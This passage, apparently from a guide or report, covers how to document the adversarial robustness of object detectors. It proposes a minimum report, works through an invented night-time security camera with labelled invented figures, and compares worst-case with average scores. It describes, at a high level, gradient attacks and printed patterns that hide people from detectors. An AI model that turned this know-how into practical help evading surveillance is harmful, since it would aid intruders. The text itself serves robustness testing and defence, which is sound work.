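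The list also includes the rule that a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. One result from Winter and colleagues doesn't fit this rule. After training on EBAD images with ε set to 50, YOLOv3 scored 68.7 per cent on clean images but 70.0 per cent under EBAD at ε = 10. The attack images may have worked poorly against the new weights, as in the earlier OSFD example. Or a detector trained only on attacked images may do slightly worse on clean ones because they have become unfamiliar.

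Detection needs some items that a classifier test can do without:

- the IoU threshold, the confidence threshold and the NMS setting
- whether the success rate counts objects or images
- separate results for each class and for small objects
- every change of image size between the camera and the network
- the delay on the product's own chip

The HEART guidance and the benchmark by Winter and colleagues already supply separate measures for different kinds of failure.

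### Robustness in a product document

Researchers write papers for other researchers, so a buyer needs a separate document about the product. An early attempt at one was IBM Research's FactSheets, which record how a team built, tested and deployed an AI model or service. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) describe how they produced FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, including object detectors. They note that some organisations will need detailed questions about adversarial attacks, because of the models those organisations build or because the stakes are high. Under this method, each organisation chooses its own questions and measures.

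A team preparing a FactSheet first interviews the people who will read it, then the people who know the facts. It drafts a template, has the developers fill it in, and asks the readers to imagine using the completed FactSheet in their own work. A robustness report would benefit from the same process. The owner of a yard should be able to find in it how often the alarm fails to sound, and a tester who wasn't involved in the original tests should be able to repeat one of the results.

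Richards and colleagues argue that "one size does not fit all", although they expect standards similar to nutrition labels to emerge eventually. Their argument is a good reason to vary the layout and level of detail, but a weaker objection to a short list of compulsory fields, because a maker can always write "not tested" for any field.

### A minimum report

| Field | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
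|---|---|---|
| System and version | Product, software build, checksum of the weights, image size | Two versions with the same name can react very differently |
| Threat model | Goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes | The result applies only to attackers who fit this description |
| Attack and settings | Code version, loss, steps, restarts, surrogates | A badly set attack makes a weak detector look strong |
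| Success and denominator | The exact rule, and what the tester divides by | One set of outcomes can give several success rates |
| Thresholds | IoU, confidence and NMS | They decide whether a borderline box counts |
| Clean baseline | The same measure without an attack, and with noise or a plain patch | It separates the attack's effect from ordinary misses |
| Measured perturbation | Change in the finished images, or share of the object covered | The setting ε means different things in different attacks |
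| Time and queries | Seconds, hardware, passes through the network, queries to the product | They show which attackers could afford the attack |
| Trials and intervals | Number of independent trials, with a confidence interval | Small samples cannot support fine distinctions |
| Results | Every attack separately, and the worst case | An average can hide one attack that always works |
| Gaps | Attacks and conditions that the tester left out | Readers may take silence for a pass |
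| Released material | Code, list of images, results for each image | Other people can find mistakes |

A checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, identifies the tested detector when its name is ambiguous. For example, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested the detector called DINO but cites the paper on an unrelated self-supervised model of the same name. Reports also need a separate field for tests that were not run. The same paper lists MM Grounding DINO among the detectors that do well under attack, then says that the team lacked the computing power to attack it.

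Per-image results are useful when a table contains an error. Winter and colleagues report the same AP-loc and CSR figures for FCOS and Mask R-CNN in every column, although the two detectors differ by 8 points in clean mAP. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other. A reader who had the per-image results could calculate the correct figures.

### The report for an invented detector

PedCam is a fictional camera that sounds an alarm when its detector finds a person in a yard at night. All figures about it are invented.

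| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System and version | PedCam 2.3, build 2310, checksum 7f3a…; the camera shrinks frames from 1280 × 720 to 640 × 360 pixels |
| Threat model | Insider: has the weights and can change every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Outsider: knows the brand, has two public surrogates and wears a printed panel. Both want to hide people |
| Attack and settings | Insider: gradient attack with 200 steps and 5 random starts, and a gradient-free attack. Outsider: one pattern, 5,000 steps over random distances, angles and brightness |
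| Success and denominator | Frames: people hidden ÷ people found on clean frames. Walks: crossings without an alarm ÷ all crossings |
| Thresholds | A person is hidden if no "person" box has both a confidence of at least 0.60 and an IoU of at least 0.5; NMS overlap 0.5 |
| Clean baseline | The detector finds 720 of 800 people in 500 frames; the results below include noise, ordinary clothes and a plain panel |
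| Measured perturbation | Largest pixel change 8 levels; LPIPS above 0.2 in 4% of frames. The panel measures 40 × 50 cm and covers 19% of a box of 0.6 × 1.75 m |
| Time and queries | Gradient attack: 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, 40 seconds per frame on one RTX 4090. Gradient-free attack: 10,000 queries to a copy. Pattern: 9 hours, no queries to the product |
| Trials and intervals | 40 walks for each kind of clothing, by 4 people on 10 evenings in random order; 95% Wilson intervals |
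| Results | See the next table |
| Gaps | Rain, groups, false alarms, outsiders who buy a camera and query it, any later build |
| Released material | Code, list of frames, results for each frame and a log of all walks; not the weights or the pattern |

| Test (invented) | Hidden | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, up to 8 levels | 22 of 720 people | 3 | 2 to 5 |
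| Gradient attack | 684 of 720 people | 95 | 93 to 96 |
| Gradient-free attack | 396 of 720 people | 55 | 51 to 59 |
| Better of the two attacks for each frame | 691 of 720 people | 96 | 94 to 97 |
| Ordinary clothes | 1 of 40 walks | 2.5 | 0 to 13 |
| Plain panel | 3 of 40 walks | 7.5 | 3 to 20 |
| Printed pattern | 14 of 40 walks | 35 | 22 to 50 |

The intervals for the frames assume that people are independent, so the true intervals are somewhat wider. The printed pattern works about a third of the time. Its interval does not overlap with the plain panel's, so the effect of a plain panel cannot account for this result. An insider with access to the weights can hide almost everyone from the detector, so the maker has a strong reason to keep the weights from leaking.

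The gradient-free attack did better than the gradient attack in a few frames, where it hid seven more people. Carlini and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. A hundred of them would have been reason to suspect a fault in the gradient attack.

A rival whose camera misses a person with the printed pattern in 20 per cent of walks could not claim to have the safer product on that figure alone. The rival would also need to show that the test used an equally strong pattern, computed in the same way for its own camera, and that its camera raises no more false alarms in an empty yard than the first camera does.

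### Worst case or average

A tester who has run several attacks can report the average result or the worst one, and the choice can change which detector looks best. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv3 after different kinds of further training, calculated from the figures that Winter and colleagues report for eight attack settings. The EBAD training images use ε = 50.

| Further training | Clean images (%) | Average of eight attacks (%) | Lowest of eight attacks (%) |
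|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Clean images only | 75.8 | 31.3 | 8.3 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.8 |
| 50% OSFD, 50% EBAD | 71.9 | 69.1 | 65.2 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD | 70.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |

The three mixtures rank in opposite orders by average and by worst case, though the gaps are too small to decide a purchase. The difference between the top two rows is more important. Training on clean images raised the average by 10 points but the worst case by only 2.3, so it adds little protection against an attacker who can choose his method.

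An average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. For example, the original YOLOv3 scores 63.7 per cent under Phantom Sponges. Adding three equally weak attacks would raise the same detector's average from 21.3 to 32.9 per cent, but its worst-case score would stay at 6.0 per cent.

The worst-case score, by contrast, penalises thorough testers. Each extra attack can lower it but never raise it, so a maker who tries ten attacks tends to look worse than one who tries two. Average and worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between testers who ran the same attacks with equal care. The worst case is still the better choice for a security claim, because an attacker will use the most effective method he knows.

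Carlini and colleagues recommend calculating the worst case separately for each image:

worst case = average over images of (lowest score on that image under any attack)

If attack A fools the detector on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and attack B on images 4 to 8, each has a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who has both can fool the detector on 80 per cent of the images. In practice, the strongest single attack reportedly often comes close to the combined rate.

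The tester should choose one attack per image, not one per object, because an attacker can submit only one version of a frame. For printed patterns, choosing a different attack for each image exaggerates the danger, because a burglar has to choose his shirt before he knows which frames the camera will record. The tester should instead report the success rate of the one pattern that works best across all images.

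### One score or a profile

A single score is easy to put in a contract, and a buyer can use it to compare twenty products. A profile gives a separate figure for each attack and each kind of failure, which makes it more difficult to use but less likely to be misread.

DetecBench shows how a single score can become uninformative. It measures robustness to blur, noise and weather by a detector's lowest mAP under any of 23 image distortions. The detectors perform reasonably well under most of these but fail almost completely under a few, such as fog and some kinds of motion blur. All 61 detectors therefore score very low, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concedes that these scores support hardly any conclusion about whether detectors that resist attacks also cope with distortions. Separate results for each distortion would be more useful to the owner of an indoor camera, for whom fog is irrelevant.

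A weighted score avoids this floor, but someone must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed detection, and a warehouse and a carmaker will answer differently. The most practical solution is a profile with one headline measure, which the maker chooses before the test to suit the product's use. For PedCam, this would be the share of walks in which the printed pattern kept the alarm silent, which was 35 per cent.

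### How much to publish

Carlini and colleagues strongly favour releasing both code and trained models, because even careful tests can contain hidden mistakes. They mention a 2018 study whose researchers spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. They also estimate that only one paper re-examines existing defences for every ten that propose new ones, so anything that makes re-examination easier is valuable. The benchmark by Winter and colleagues lacks a whole-image vanishing attack, which they could have included if code for one had been public.

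The case for releasing the weights is much weaker for a product in use. A detector that withstands transferred attacks can fail almost completely under an attack computed on its own weights, as DINO did. A maker who publishes the weights gives outsiders what they need to run such an attack.

Developers can withhold a detector's weights and still test it against an attacker who has them. The cryptographers' rule mentioned earlier only forbids relying on secrecy for protection, and does not require developers to make attacks easier.

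Whether to publish attack code is harder to decide. Code that adds faint noise to a video stream is of little use to someone who cannot access the stream, and other testers need it to check the result. Anyone can print a finished pattern and use it without skill, so the maker should share it only with testers who agree to keep it private. Those testers could also run new attacks on the real weights at the maker's premises or an independent laboratory.

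Results for each image carry less risk, and if they include the boxes and confidences, others can recalculate the scores with different thresholds. The results can still show an attacker where the detector is weakest, for example at the far fence, so the maker should withhold those details until it fixes the weakness.
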